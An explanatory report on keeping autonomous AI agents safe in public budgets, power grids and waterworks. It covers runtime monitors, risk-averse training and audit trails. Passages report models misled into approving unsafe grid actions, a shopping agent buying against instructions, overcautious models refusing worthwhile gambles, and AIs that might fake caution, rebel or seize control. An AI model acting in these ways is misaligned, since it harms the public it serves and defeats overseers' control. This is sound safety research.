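Losses that arise after the agent has acted are the hardest for a cap to catch. Bid B in the earlier example could pass a cap on the contract price and still cost the ministry €50 million if the supplier collapsed. A cheap boiler can come with 15 years of expensive maintenance. A guarantee or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, costs nothing on the day the ministry signs it but can require payments later.

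HM Treasury's rules cover more than most payment software does. They require consent for guarantees, indemnities and other decisions that create future liabilities, unless the department has delegated authority for them. They also treat naming a preferred bidder before a project's business case is approved as a possible commitment, because it makes the project harder to reject. An agent could name a bidder in an email before any payment is recorded. To catch such commitments, the department would have to check the agent's messages as well as its payments, and deduct the maximum cost of each promise from the budget on the day the agent makes it. An unlimited indemnity has no maximum cost, so no cap can cover it and a person would have to decide whether to grant it.

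## How can an autonomous system be kept within the safe limits of a grid or a waterworks?

Grids and waterworks have physical operating limits, such as a line's maximum load or a reservoir's maximum level. These are harder to enforce than a spending limit because the safety of one action depends on the condition of the whole system. A payment program can check a spending limit with one subtraction, and if it refuses a payment, the money usually stays safely in the account while someone decides what to do.

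Suppose three identical power lines supply a town that uses 240 megawatts (MW), and each line can safely carry 100 MW. The lines share the load equally, so each carries 80 MW. If a storm brings down one line, the other two immediately carry 120 MW each. Protective equipment disconnects a line that stays overloaded, which shifts its load onto the last line. That line is soon disconnected too, and the whole town loses power in a cascading failure, even though every line was within its limit before the storm.

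Switching off can also cause harm. A grid's supply and demand must always match, so a controller that shuts itself down during an imbalance leaves someone else to correct it within seconds. A water company that stops its pumps to prevent an overflow may cut off a hospital's water.

### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance means checking a controller's actions during operation and switching to a simpler trusted controller when needed. The Simplex design does this with three parts. An advanced controller, which may be an AI system that nobody can fully verify, runs the plant most of the time. A trusted controller does a simpler job that engineers can verify, such as closing a valve. A monitor decides which of them is in charge:

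1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the plant after that action.
3. If the trusted controller could still keep the plant within its limits from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over, and in many designs it keeps control until the plant is well clear of the limit.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it is within every limit now. It is recoverable if the trusted controller can also keep the system within every limit from then on. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car moving at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit the wall, but it isn't recoverable because the car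 can't stop in time.

Runtime assurance has already saved at least one aircraft, in a case where the "advanced controller" was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

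The design suits AI well because verifying the monitor and the trusted controller gets no harder as the advanced controller becomes more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat that work whenever a supplier updates the AI.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if the monitor or the trusted controller stops running, for instance because the operating system under them crashes. The prediction must also be accurate, and someone has to work out which states are recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats identifying these states as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. Engineers may be unable to map all the recoverable states of a complex system in advance. The monitor can instead simulate what would happen if the trusted controller took over now, but small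 errors tend to grow as the simulation runs further ahead.

The trusted controller also needs a safe state to put the system in. For a car, that can mean stopping. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so Hobbs and colleagues describe fallback controllers that fly it in a safe circle. A grid is more like the aeroplane, because it has to keep running.

### A reservoir that is nearly full

Suppose an AI controller is filling a reservoir before a dry summer. The reservoir covers 50,000 square metres, and its level must not exceed 20 metres. Water enters at 25 cubic metres a second, which raises the level by 3 centimetres a minute. The trusted controller can only close the inlet valve.

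The valve takes ten minutes to close. The flow falls steadily during that time but still raises the level by another 15 centimetres. At full inflow, any level between 19.85 and 20 metres is therefore admissible but not recoverable. If the monitor acted only when the water reached 20 metres, the level would peak at 20.15 metres.

The monitor also has to allow for its own delays and errors. If it checks the level every two minutes, the water can rise 6 centimetres between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes a common way to allow for this, which is to switch earlier by a margin based on the fastest possible rate of change and the time between checks. If the sensor may also read up to 10 centimetres too low, then

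switching level = 20 − 0.15 − 0.06 − 0.10 = 19.69 metres

The 31-centimetre margin leaves 15,500 cubic metres of storage unused. A faster valve or a better sensor would recover some of it. But an allowance for sensor error works only if the error is no larger than the allowance. At Taum Sauk, the sensors read more than a metre too low, so a 10-centimetre allowance would have been too small.

Now suppose a storm is coming, and for ten hours a river will add 5 cubic metres of water a second that no valve can stop. The trusted controller can open an outlet, but releasing more than 3 cubic metres a second would flood homes downstream. Even at that rate, the level will rise by about 14 centimetres an hour. To stay below 20 metres, the water must be at about 18.2 metres when the storm begins. The switching level now depends on a weather forecast, and the monitor may have to overrule the AI before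 the storm arrives.

### The N-1 rule

Grid operators plan for failures with the N-1 rule, which requires the system to survive the loss of any one of its N components in service, such as a line or a power station. In the earlier example with three lines, the rule limits the town's supply to 200 MW, because that is all two lines can carry if the third fails.

The monitor can apply N-1 to every action an autonomous controller proposes. Suppose the town is using 120 MW at night and the controller proposes to take one of the three lines out of service for maintenance. The other two would carry 60 MW each, well below their limit. But if one of them then failed, the last line would have to carry all 120 MW, which is over its limit. The monitor should refuse the proposal, even though it would pass a check of the immediate loads.

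Checking each action against possible equipment failures takes a lot of computing. A test grid often used in research has 186 lines and 62 generators, so checking one action against the loss of each takes 248 simulations. A controller that compares 1,000 possible actions would need 248,000. Real grids are larger. The operator MISO, which covers 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, evaluates about 10,000 possible failures, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*.

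*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a simpler check, which simulates each proposed action and refuses any that would overload a line. When it refuses an action, it searches a short list of alternatives for a safe one that changes as few of the proposed controls as possible. A short list is quick to search, but in a severe emergency it may not contain a safe action. Adding N-1 to the check would mean repeating the simulation for each possible failure.

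N-1 also covers only one failure at a time. A storm can bring down two lines together, and a faulty controller could open ten switches within a second. Capping how many switches the controller may operate in a given period would limit the damage from such a fault, much as a rate cap limits an agent's spending.

### Checks that use the wrong data

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a check that tries out a language model's grid commands in a computer model of the network before releasing them. In 500 trials on a simulated grid, the check stopped all 421 unsafe proposals. These came from a program set up to propose dangerous actions in place of a language model, so the trials don't show how often a real language model would propose something dangerous.

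In those trials the computer model matched the simulated grid. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, notes that the rate of unsafe acceptance in Rafy's work rose to 30 per cent when the check used line capacities that were 20 per cent too high. A check that uses the same wrong data as the agent will approve the agent's mistakes.

Xia simulated a local grid with many solar panels, where an operator had to decide whether the panels could safely export more power. After an attacker corrupted the shared data, a check based on that data approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests. A second check, which also used separate readings from electricity meters, approved 3.1 per cent. But it also refused 22 per cent of safe requests, all of them within 1 per cent of the voltage limit. Attacks designed to defeat the second check got 20 per cent of unsafe requests approved.

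Xia also had Claude models propose the actions. The models often compared the data with the meters without being told to, but a misleading note or an error in the grid's records led them to approve unsafe requests. The separate check blocked nearly all of these requests. A utility is therefore safer if the check runs every time, whatever data the model examines.

### How well does AI run a simulated grid?

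From 2019 to 2023, researchers tested AI controllers in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which attracted more than 300 participants. Each controller ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps through 24 separate weeks, and a week ended early if any customer lost power. A controller scored 0 for doing as well as one that did nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 for also cutting operating costs.

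In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines. The winner averaged 59.26, and no entrant completed nine of the 24 weeks. In the other track, the share of renewable energy varied. The winner averaged 51.06, and no entrant completed seven of the weeks. All seven had one of the two highest shares of renewables, 27 or 32 per cent, and 32 per cent was slightly outside the range in the training data.

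The ten best teams in each track all had their controllers simulate an action before taking it. In the renewables track, a simple program that tried out 200 suitable actions came second with 49.32 points, less than two points behind the winner. Much of the success therefore came from checking actions before using them, and learning added less than the headline result might suggest.

Newer controllers do much better. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested controllers on a small grid with 14 substations. With no intervention, the grid ran for 10.5 per cent of the test period on average. The best controller kept it running for 98.4 per cent, but the weakest learning controller managed only 1.1 per cent, far worse than doing nothing. The best controller was rewarded only for keeping the grid running. When the reward combined several goals, the controller's average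 survival fell from 7,937 steps to 4,484, out of a possible 8,064.

In November 2026, *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* reported a test on a larger grid, with 186 lines and week-long scenarios. The controller completed 706 of 764 scenarios, compared with 152 for doing nothing. It still failed in about one week in 13, far more often than a utility would accept, although the simulated weeks are probably harder than most real ones.

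Without the component that adjusts generation, the controller in that test completed only 682 scenarios, but these included 19 that the full version had failed. A change that improves the average can still cause new failures, so a utility should check which scenarios an update breaks. The controller also behaved differently on the competition's computers, where a quirk of the platform made part of its calculations use the grid's original layout even after the controller had changed it. The researchers' local tests could not have revealed this fault because their calculations used the current layout.

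Real grids are also much bigger. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) tested a program on data from German grid operators, covering about 3,000 connection points and 5,000 lines and other links. The program searched for network layouts that reduced the need to change power stations' output to avoid overloads. In simulation, it cut those changes by about 7 per cent, but it took a median of about 34 minutes of computing time for each hour it planned. That is fast enough for planning ahead but far too slow to stop a cascading failure. The researchers have since made the method faster.

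AI already has direct control in at least one part of a national grid. Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, activates reserve power, which it calls control energy, when generation and consumption drift apart. Its staff often had no time to analyse all the data and choose the cheapest market, and Swissgrid (2026) says control energy is now "deployed completely automatically by AI". This is a narrower job than rerouting power around a broken line.

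There is less evidence for waterworks. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) reviews AI-controlled machines in critical infrastructure, and its examples from water systems are robots that inspect pipes, tunnels and dams. These robots can contribute to a disaster by missing a crack, but they don't operate valves. Good results on simulated grids are weak evidence of how an AI controller would handle a reservoir, where a mistake may take hours to become visible.

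### What official guidance says

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Australia's cyber security centre published joint guidance with other US agencies and partners in five other countries. It covers the use of AI in operational technology (OT), the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), warns that AI may invent false information and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. It concludes that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

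The guidance is voluntary and doesn't ban AI control, despite that strong wording. "Safety" here means physical safety. The guidance advises operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand, which would make a manual fallback less useful each year.

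The Simplex design fits this guidance fairly well. In the reservoir example, the AI decides how fast to fill the reservoir, and ordinary software decides when to close the valve. The AI makes no safety decision as long as the switching level is right. If the utility also let the AI produce the storm forecast used to set that level, the AI would be making part of the safety decision.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to write a plan for regulating AI. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) advises the regulator but is not its policy. It recommends developing assurance methods for systems with "limited control" before attempting full autonomy, and starting with uses that pose little safety risk.

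Adelard rates the risk of an AI component that can significantly affect safety as medium when its failures are easy to detect and high when they are not. Outputs that are plausible but wrong are the hardest failures to detect. Where failures are detectable, Adelard suggests combining hard limits on the AI's outputs with conventional monitors. An AI system that shuts down a plant as a precaution also has to be reliable, because every false alarm causes an outage.

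Equipment suppliers have proposed a firmer rule. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group hosted by the International Society of Automation, sets out "bright-line" criteria based on how serious a failure would be. The briefing is not the society's official position. It distinguishes generative AI, such as language models, from deterministic machine learning, which always gives the same output for the same input.

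| Importance of the controlled system | Generative AI | Deterministic machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as systems whose failure could cause a cascading blackout | Advises; a person decides | May act alone |
| Medium | Advises; a person decides | May act alone |
| Lowest | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The briefing sets its strict boundary between the highest and medium levels, but generative AI needs a person's decision at both levels. In practice, only the boundary between the medium and lowest levels matters for a language model.

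Determinism is also a weak test of safety. A deterministic system is easier to test, but it can be wrong in the same way every time, as Robodebt was. In one of the briefing's fictional examples, an operator follows advice based on a wrong machine-learning forecast and lets a charging station draw more power, which overloads the local network. The outage happens even though the system uses no generative AI and a person is involved. The briefing proposes software that checks the decision against live grid data, which is closer to runtime assurance than to a bright-line rule.

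### Crises that are too fast for people

Requiring a person's approval could make some emergencies worse, because a cascade may be over before an operator has read the first alarm. Sharma and Pursiainen deal with this by matching the kind of oversight to the task:

| Oversight mode | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Nothing during routine operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds or stopping a cascade |
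| Human on the loop | Supervise, and override if necessary | Steady operation and predicting maintenance needs |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action first | Restoring service and reconfiguring the network |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Unexpected crises and disaster recovery |

A cascade with an unforeseen cause fits both the first and the last of these modes. People are too slow to stop it, but an AI system may behave unpredictably in a situation unlike its training data. The 2020 competition somewhat supports that worry, since the unfinished weeks in one track were those with the most renewable energy.

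Sharma and Pursiainen allow several modes to operate at once, so a utility could divide the work by time. In the first seconds, automatic protection acts within limits people set in advance. This doesn't need advanced AI, since grids already disconnect overloaded lines automatically. Over the following hours, people decide how to restore service and which areas get power first.

The case for wider autonomy is strongest in the minutes after automatic protection acts, when operators may still be working out what has failed. Simple protection saves a line by shifting its load onto other lines, which can spread a cascade that a controller with a view of the whole grid might stop. An AI controller could choose from actions that have already passed an N-1 check, and a monitor could refuse any command outside that set. But speed also makes errors more dangerous. CISA warns that problems with AI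 in direct control can escalate before operators become aware of them, and if operators are too slow to stop a cascade, they will also be too slow to intervene when the controller is causing it.

Human operators also make mistakes in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress narrows people's attention and leads to more misjudgements. A fair test would put AI controllers and trained operators through the same simulated emergencies, including some unlike anything in the AI's training data. The competition scores don't show which would perform better, because they compare controllers only with each other and with doing nothing.

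## Can caution be built into the system itself?

Spending limits and runtime monitors block actions that an agent has already chosen. Designers can also try to make the agent choose more cautiously. They can write caution into its objective, so that it counts rare losses when it compares options, or train a language model to behave cautiously without being told to. Most of the evidence on the training approach dates from 2026.

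### A limit on average harm

In a constrained decision process, each action adds to two running totals, a reward and a cost. The designer sets a bound d on the cost, and the agent has to

maximise expected total reward, while keeping expected total cost ≤ d

For the boiler agent, the reward could be the money it saves and the cost could be what the ministry loses when a supplier fails. The ministry then only has to choose the bound on the cost, without deciding how many euros of savings make up for a euro of loss.

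The weakness is that the bound applies to an average. Bid B has a 1 per cent chance of a €50 million loss, so its expected cost is €500,000, and the agent may choose it if the bound is €600,000 per contract. A certain overrun of €500,000 has the same expected cost, so the bound does not distinguish it from a small chance of a disastrous loss. A bound on the average over many contracts is looser still. With an average bound of €600,000, 400 contracts may have a combined expected cost of €240 million. If 399 of them are harmless, the last could have a 50 per cent chance of losing €400 million.

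The same problem arises when developers limit the average harmfulness of a language model's replies. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that very safe replies can offset harmful ones in the average, which leaves room for rare but severe harm.

### Limits on the worst cases

A chance constraint limits how often a large loss may happen:

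probability that the loss exceeds L ≤ δ

The ministry's rule from the start, that no contract may carry more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing over €10 million, is a chance constraint. It excludes Bid B but doesn't limit how far a loss can exceed the threshold, so a contract with a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing €5 billion would pass. Small chances also add up. If each of 400 contracts has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing over €10 million and the losses are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is 33 per cent.

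Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take the size of the loss into account, because it is the average outcome within a stated worst fraction of cases. Suppose programme A yields 100 for certain, while programme B yields 130 with probability 0.95 and loses 200 otherwise. B has the higher mean, 0.95 × 130 − 0.05 × 200 = 113.5. But the worst 5 per cent of its cases are all losses of 200, so its CVaR at that level is −200, compared with 100 for A.

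| Cases counted | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 100 | −200 |
| Worst 10% | 100 | −35 |
| Worst 20% | 100 | 47.5 |
| Worst 50% | 100 | 97 |
| All | 100 | 113.5 |

An agent that maximises CVaR picks A if it averages over less than the worst 55 per cent of cases, and B if it averages over more. Lowering the fraction therefore makes the agent more cautious. A designer can also keep the overall average as the objective and use CVaR as a limit, for instance by ruling out any programme whose average over the worst 5 per cent of cases is below zero.

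To train an agent on CVaR, a designer needs a formula that an algorithm can improve step by step. For a worst fraction α, a standard one is

CVaR = the highest value, over all thresholds t, of t − (average shortfall below t) ÷ α

For B with α = 0.10, the best threshold is 130. The outcome falls 330 short of it in 5 per cent of cases, so the average shortfall across all cases is 16.5. This gives 130 − 16.5 ÷ 0.10 = −35, as in the table.

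CVaR can still understate the risk of a disaster that is much rarer than the fraction it covers. If Bid B's supplier had a 1-in-1,000 chance of collapse instead of 1 in 100, the average of the bid's worst 5 per cent of outcomes would be a saving of €960,000, almost the same as Bid A's €1 million. The ministry would have to look at the worst 0.1 per cent of outcomes to see the €50 million loss clearly, and it would need a good estimate of the probability of an event that happens once in 1,000 contracts.

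The agent also has to calculate CVaR for the whole programme. Suppose it takes Bid B 100 times. In the worst 1 per cent of cases, the ministry's average loss is about €29 million if the failures are independent and €5 billion if they share one cause. An agent that checks each contract separately would calculate the same CVaR either way.

### Training a language model on its worst answers

Developers commonly train language models to raise the average rating from a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) instead concentrated training on the worst-rated answers, and the resulting model got the best average score on the most difficult prompts. This method fixes the degree of caution during training, so a developer who wants a different degree has to train another model.

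Liu and colleagues trained a single model with an adjustable setting. During training, an algorithm repeatedly picked a fraction at random, gave it to the model along with the prompt, and rewarded the model for improving that worst fraction of its answers. After training, an operator can choose the fraction without retraining the model. The adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each fraction. Feeding the fraction directly into the model's parameters gave more reliable control than stating it in the prompt.

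A ministry might want one agent that is lenient about buying pencils and strict about buying boilers. The ministry would have to make sure the agent couldn't change this setting, as it would with a spending limit. The experiments used small models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and tested for harmful text rather than spending decisions.

A deeper obstacle to using this method for budgets is that its "worst cases" are the worst answers the model might give to a prompt, and the reward model gives each answer a single score. An agent that always answered "Bid B" would have no worst answers to improve. The risk in that answer comes from what the supplier does later, so training would have to score it against many simulated futures, including some in which the supplier collapses.

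### Constant absolute risk aversion

A more ambitious idea is to give the AI a lasting preference for safer gains. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose this in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which the agent values its wealth w, in dollars, by the formula

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

The coefficient a sets the degree of caution. Each extra dollar adds less value than the last, and the total never exceeds 1. "Constant" means the agent makes the same choices whether it has $1 in the bank or $1 million.

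The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed sum that the agent considers equally good. If X is the gamble's payoff, then under CARA

certainty equivalent = −(1/a) × ln(average of e^(−aX))

With the illustrative risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to the agent. The agent would therefore take a guaranteed $40 instead, although the gamble pays $50 on average.

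The purpose is to protect against misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing control of everything. If it is risk-neutral, its developers would have to offer it more than half of everything to keep it cooperating. A CARA agent gains almost nothing from money beyond the first few hundred dollars, so it mostly cares which option is more likely to pay. If it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise, an offer of $394, or about 10 cents a day spread over time, is enough.

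Thornley and MacAskill give several reasons for choosing constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over other kinds of risk aversion. A CARA agent is equally reluctant to gamble whether it is rich or poor, so trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns. The preference should also survive the AI's own reflection, because an agent that rejects a gamble once will also reject 100 independent copies of it, so thinking about the long run gives it no reason to start taking risks.

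### Whose money is the agent cautious about?

This proposal concerns the AI's own resources, but a public budget belongs to someone else. Thornley and MacAskill argue that the right pay scheme can give a risk-averse AI almost any attitude to risk with other people's money. They compare this to a hedge fund, where most traders are cautious with their own savings, but their bosses set salaries and bonuses so that they take more risk with the fund's money.

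An agent with CARA preferences isn't automatically careful with taxpayers' money. Suppose the ministry pays the boiler agent $100 for every €1 million it saves and nothing when it makes a loss. Bid A earns the agent $100 for certain. Bid B earns it $200 with 99 per cent probability, which is worth $194 to the agent even at a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, so it picks Bid B.

The ministry could also fine the agent $100 for every €1 million it loses. A collapse would then cost the agent $5,000, so it would pick Bid A. But if the agent had only $300 to lose, it would value Bid B at $109 and pick Bid B again. Limited liability can therefore make even a very risk-averse agent reckless with public money.

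An alternative is to train the agent to adopt the risk preferences of the people it serves. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested whether models' choices suited the person they were acting for. The models made reasonable decisions in simplified cases but did less well in more complex ones.

### The problem of scale

A ministry might instead apply the CARA formula directly to its own budget. At a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, this would make the agent too cautious to be useful. An even chance of saving $1 million would be worth about $69 to it, and so would an even chance of saving $1 billion. A 99 per cent chance of saving $1 million would be worth about $460, so the agent would choose a guaranteed $500 instead.

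Losses distort its choices even more. The agent would give up about $7,900 to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $10,000.

A smaller coefficient helps, such as the 0.000001 per dollar that Thornley and MacAskill also consider. It makes an agent nearly risk-neutral about sums of around $1,000, and an even chance of $1 million is then worth about $380,000 to the agent. Keeping a misaligned AI cooperative would cost about $3.94 million instead of $394, but they think this could still be economical for a very capable system.

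But no single coefficient suits contracts of very different sizes. The boiler agent prefers Bid A to Bid B only if its coefficient is at least about 0.000000023 per euro. With that coefficient, a 50% chance of saving €100 million is worth only about €26 million, roughly half the average saving of €50 million. A government that can absorb a failed project would probably consider that too cautious.

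The agent's stable preferences are also a drawback here. A CARA agent that rejects Bid B once would reject it for each of 100 contracts with independent risks. A ministry might well choose Bid B every time, because it has the higher average and would rarely produce an overall loss across that many contracts.

### From small bets to enormous ones

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but its caution matters most when the stakes are large. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned on small bets carries over to large ones. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it prizes many orders of magnitude larger. The model chose between a cautious option, with a higher chance of a moderate payoff, and a risky one, with a lower chance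 of an enormous payoff.

| Method | What it does | Cautious choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to imitate worked, cautious answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | Does the same, but includes questions with equally good options | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Trains the model to favour the cautious answer in each pair | 52% |
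| Activation steering | Adds a pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

This is a large change from a small amount of training data. Even with the best methods, the model still chose the risky option in about 30 per cent of cases, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

A separate reward model, trained to score written reasoning, scored properly cautious reasoning higher than reckless or timid reasoning in 99.6 per cent of pairs. Comparing two answers is easier than producing one, so this doesn't show that the model would choose well itself. But it suggests that a ministry might get more from a separate checker than from the agent's own caution.

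The results held for other model sizes and families, with some exceptions. An earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models but better on Llama. It also reports that the caution partly transferred to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money.

A public body would face a milder version of the same problem. It can let an agent practise on thousands of small purchases, but it can't rehearse with real €50 million contracts, and simulated ones may not be a perfect substitute. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that attaching consequences to a bet made some models, including Opus 5, more cautious when they chose on behalf of an AI.

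### Writing caution into a model's character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing the kind of agent they wanted instead of showing it correct answers. Thornley is a co-author here too. Their method works as follows:

1. The researchers write a "constitution" of 8 to 13 first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". It includes the CARA formula with a coefficient of 0.01.
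2. The model answers an open-ended question about a risky decision without seeing the constitution.
3. A frozen copy of the same model, which does see the constitution, rates how likely it would have been to write each word.
4. Training shifts the model towards the words that the copy rated as more likely.

They repeated this for 500 rounds on 960 situations, from personal finance to incident response. None of the situations used the main test's format, a menu of options with numerical probabilities. The two Gemma models became about as cautious as the copies that were given the constitution. The two Qwen models improved much less. Statements about identity worked better than step-by-step rules, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

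The researchers then changed the format of the questions by placing the decision inside a longer document, making the model act through a software tool, replacing numbers with words such as "likely", or asking the model to split a budget. Across these four formats, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models acted with the intended caution 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods did so between 46 and 57 per cent of the time. On Gemma, those older methods did as well or better. The comparison also favours character training somewhat, because the researchers picked the best of 12 trained versions but ran each rival method once.

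The budget question is the most relevant to public spending. When the models trained on worked answers or preferred pairs had no list of options to choose from, they often put the entire budget into the gamble. They had learned to be cautious on one kind of question, and a ministry that tested its agent only on similar questions would have missed the problem.

### Too much caution, and other side effects

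Dhoot and colleagues also offered gambles that a properly calibrated agent should accept. The larger Gemma model (31 billion parameters) was too cautious on all of them, answering without doing the calculation its constitution called for. A maintenance agent with this fault would turn down worthwhile repairs and might appear safe until the pipes failed.

The model's caution transferred only weakly to decisions about a user's money. Under its constitution, the model was supposed to apply its caution to its own resources and follow a user's preferences when handling the user's, so a low score could mean either that it failed to generalise or that it followed its instructions. An agent that follows its client's preferences would be more useful to a ministry than one that applies its own, but the test measured only how often the model made the CARA choice.

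Training also changed behaviour it did not target. All four models became more willing to choose a quick reward over a better one later. If that carried over to procurement, an agent trained to avoid gambles might become worse at avoiding delayed losses, for example by choosing a cheap boiler with expensive maintenance. Power-seeking answers changed only modestly, and general knowledge scores barely changed.

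Developers may already be making models more cautious without intending to. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a fall of 2 to 8 per cent in its willingness to take risks. The effect persisted under prompts meant to counteract it, and they warn that it can discourage models from taking valuable risks. If a public body adds its own caution training without first measuring how cautious the model already is, it could therefore make the model too cautious.

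### Objections and replies

A commenter on the EA Forum objected to *Risk-Averse AIs* that nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI any chosen set of preferences, and that developers who could make it want paperclips in a risk-averse way could presumably stop it from wanting paperclips at all. Thornley and MacAskill reply that risk aversion is a much easier target, because many degrees of it would work, the AI's other goals need not be right, and trainers can check a choice between gambles more easily than a million lines of code.

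An AI might also pretend to be cautious during training. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge this danger but think developers could instil caution before an AI becomes capable of such deception. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. This shows that a model can quickly learn to give cautious answers, but not how long the caution lasts. They concede that an AI nearly certain of winning would rebel anyway, so the method is meant for systems that still see a real chance of failure.

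A more serious objection for public services is that a very risk-averse agent may refuse instructions. An agent whose only goal is public welfare, and which applies the CARA formula to it, might reject a plan that would almost certainly help millions of people because the plan slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe. It might also take drastic steps of its own to prevent one. Thornley and MacAskill respond that developers shouldn't combine CARA with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare. They recommend an agent that mainly follows instructions within fixed rules. A utility company would then have to decide when a small risk of flooding is worth taking, rather than rely on the agent's caution to settle it.

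Critics also worry that if a few hundred dollars can keep an AI loyal, a dishonest bidder might bribe it with the same amount. Proponents reply that such an AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than how large it is, and that any outsider's offer could be a test.

The arithmetic supports that reply. Suppose an agent with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 expects pay worth $394 and would lose everything if caught taking a bribe. It would refuse a $100 bribe if it thought the chance of getting caught was above about 1.2 per cent, and a bribe of any size if it thought the chance was above about 2 per cent. A risk-neutral agent would accept a large enough bribe at almost any chance of getting caught. But even the risk-averse agent is deterred only if it believes that someone is checking.

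## What do audit trails and human review catch?

People can check an autonomous system by approving its decisions before it acts or by examining its audit trail afterwards. An audit trail is a protected record that lets someone else reconstruct what a system did, on what data and under whose authority. Auditors can use this record without understanding the model's inner workings. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as the capacity for systematic, independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain how the system reaches its answers.

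### One payment, from authority to result

Suppose the boiler agent pays a supplier an advance of €84,000. A complete record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Finance director's signed permission for heating advances up to €100,000 | Whether the agent could make this payment |
| Data seen | Contract, invoice and business register entry, as they stood at 10:02 | Whether the facts were right |
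| Model | Exact version, instructions and settings | Whether a rerun gives the same answer |
| Options considered | Pay all, pay half, ask a person | Whether a safer choice existed |
| Checks passed | Under the cap, no duplicate invoice, bank account matches the contract | Whether the controls ran |
| Action | €84,000 sent at 10:04, with the bank's reference | What the agent did |
| Result | Boiler working, three weeks late | Whether the decision turned out well |

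Someone has to add the last entry months later. Without it, an auditor can't tell whether the agent's cheap suppliers tend to fail.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises federal departments to log all of an agent's actions in a system the agent cannot change. For each tool use, they should record the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of information the agent entered. To protect privacy, they should record the actual values only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires it. Payments surely meet that condition, because a log showing only that the agent entered "an amount" would be useless.

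Different organisations often hold different parts of a record. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has the order, the payment company has the charge and the agent's provider has the instruction. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction.

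Luitel proposes that the provider turn the instruction into machine-readable limits, get the user's approval, and sign a record that links the user, agent and task. Every company would then record the task's reference number, and the shop would check the limits before completing the sale. Google's Agent Payments Protocol does part of this, but it doesn't settle who bears a loss or how long each company must keep its evidence.

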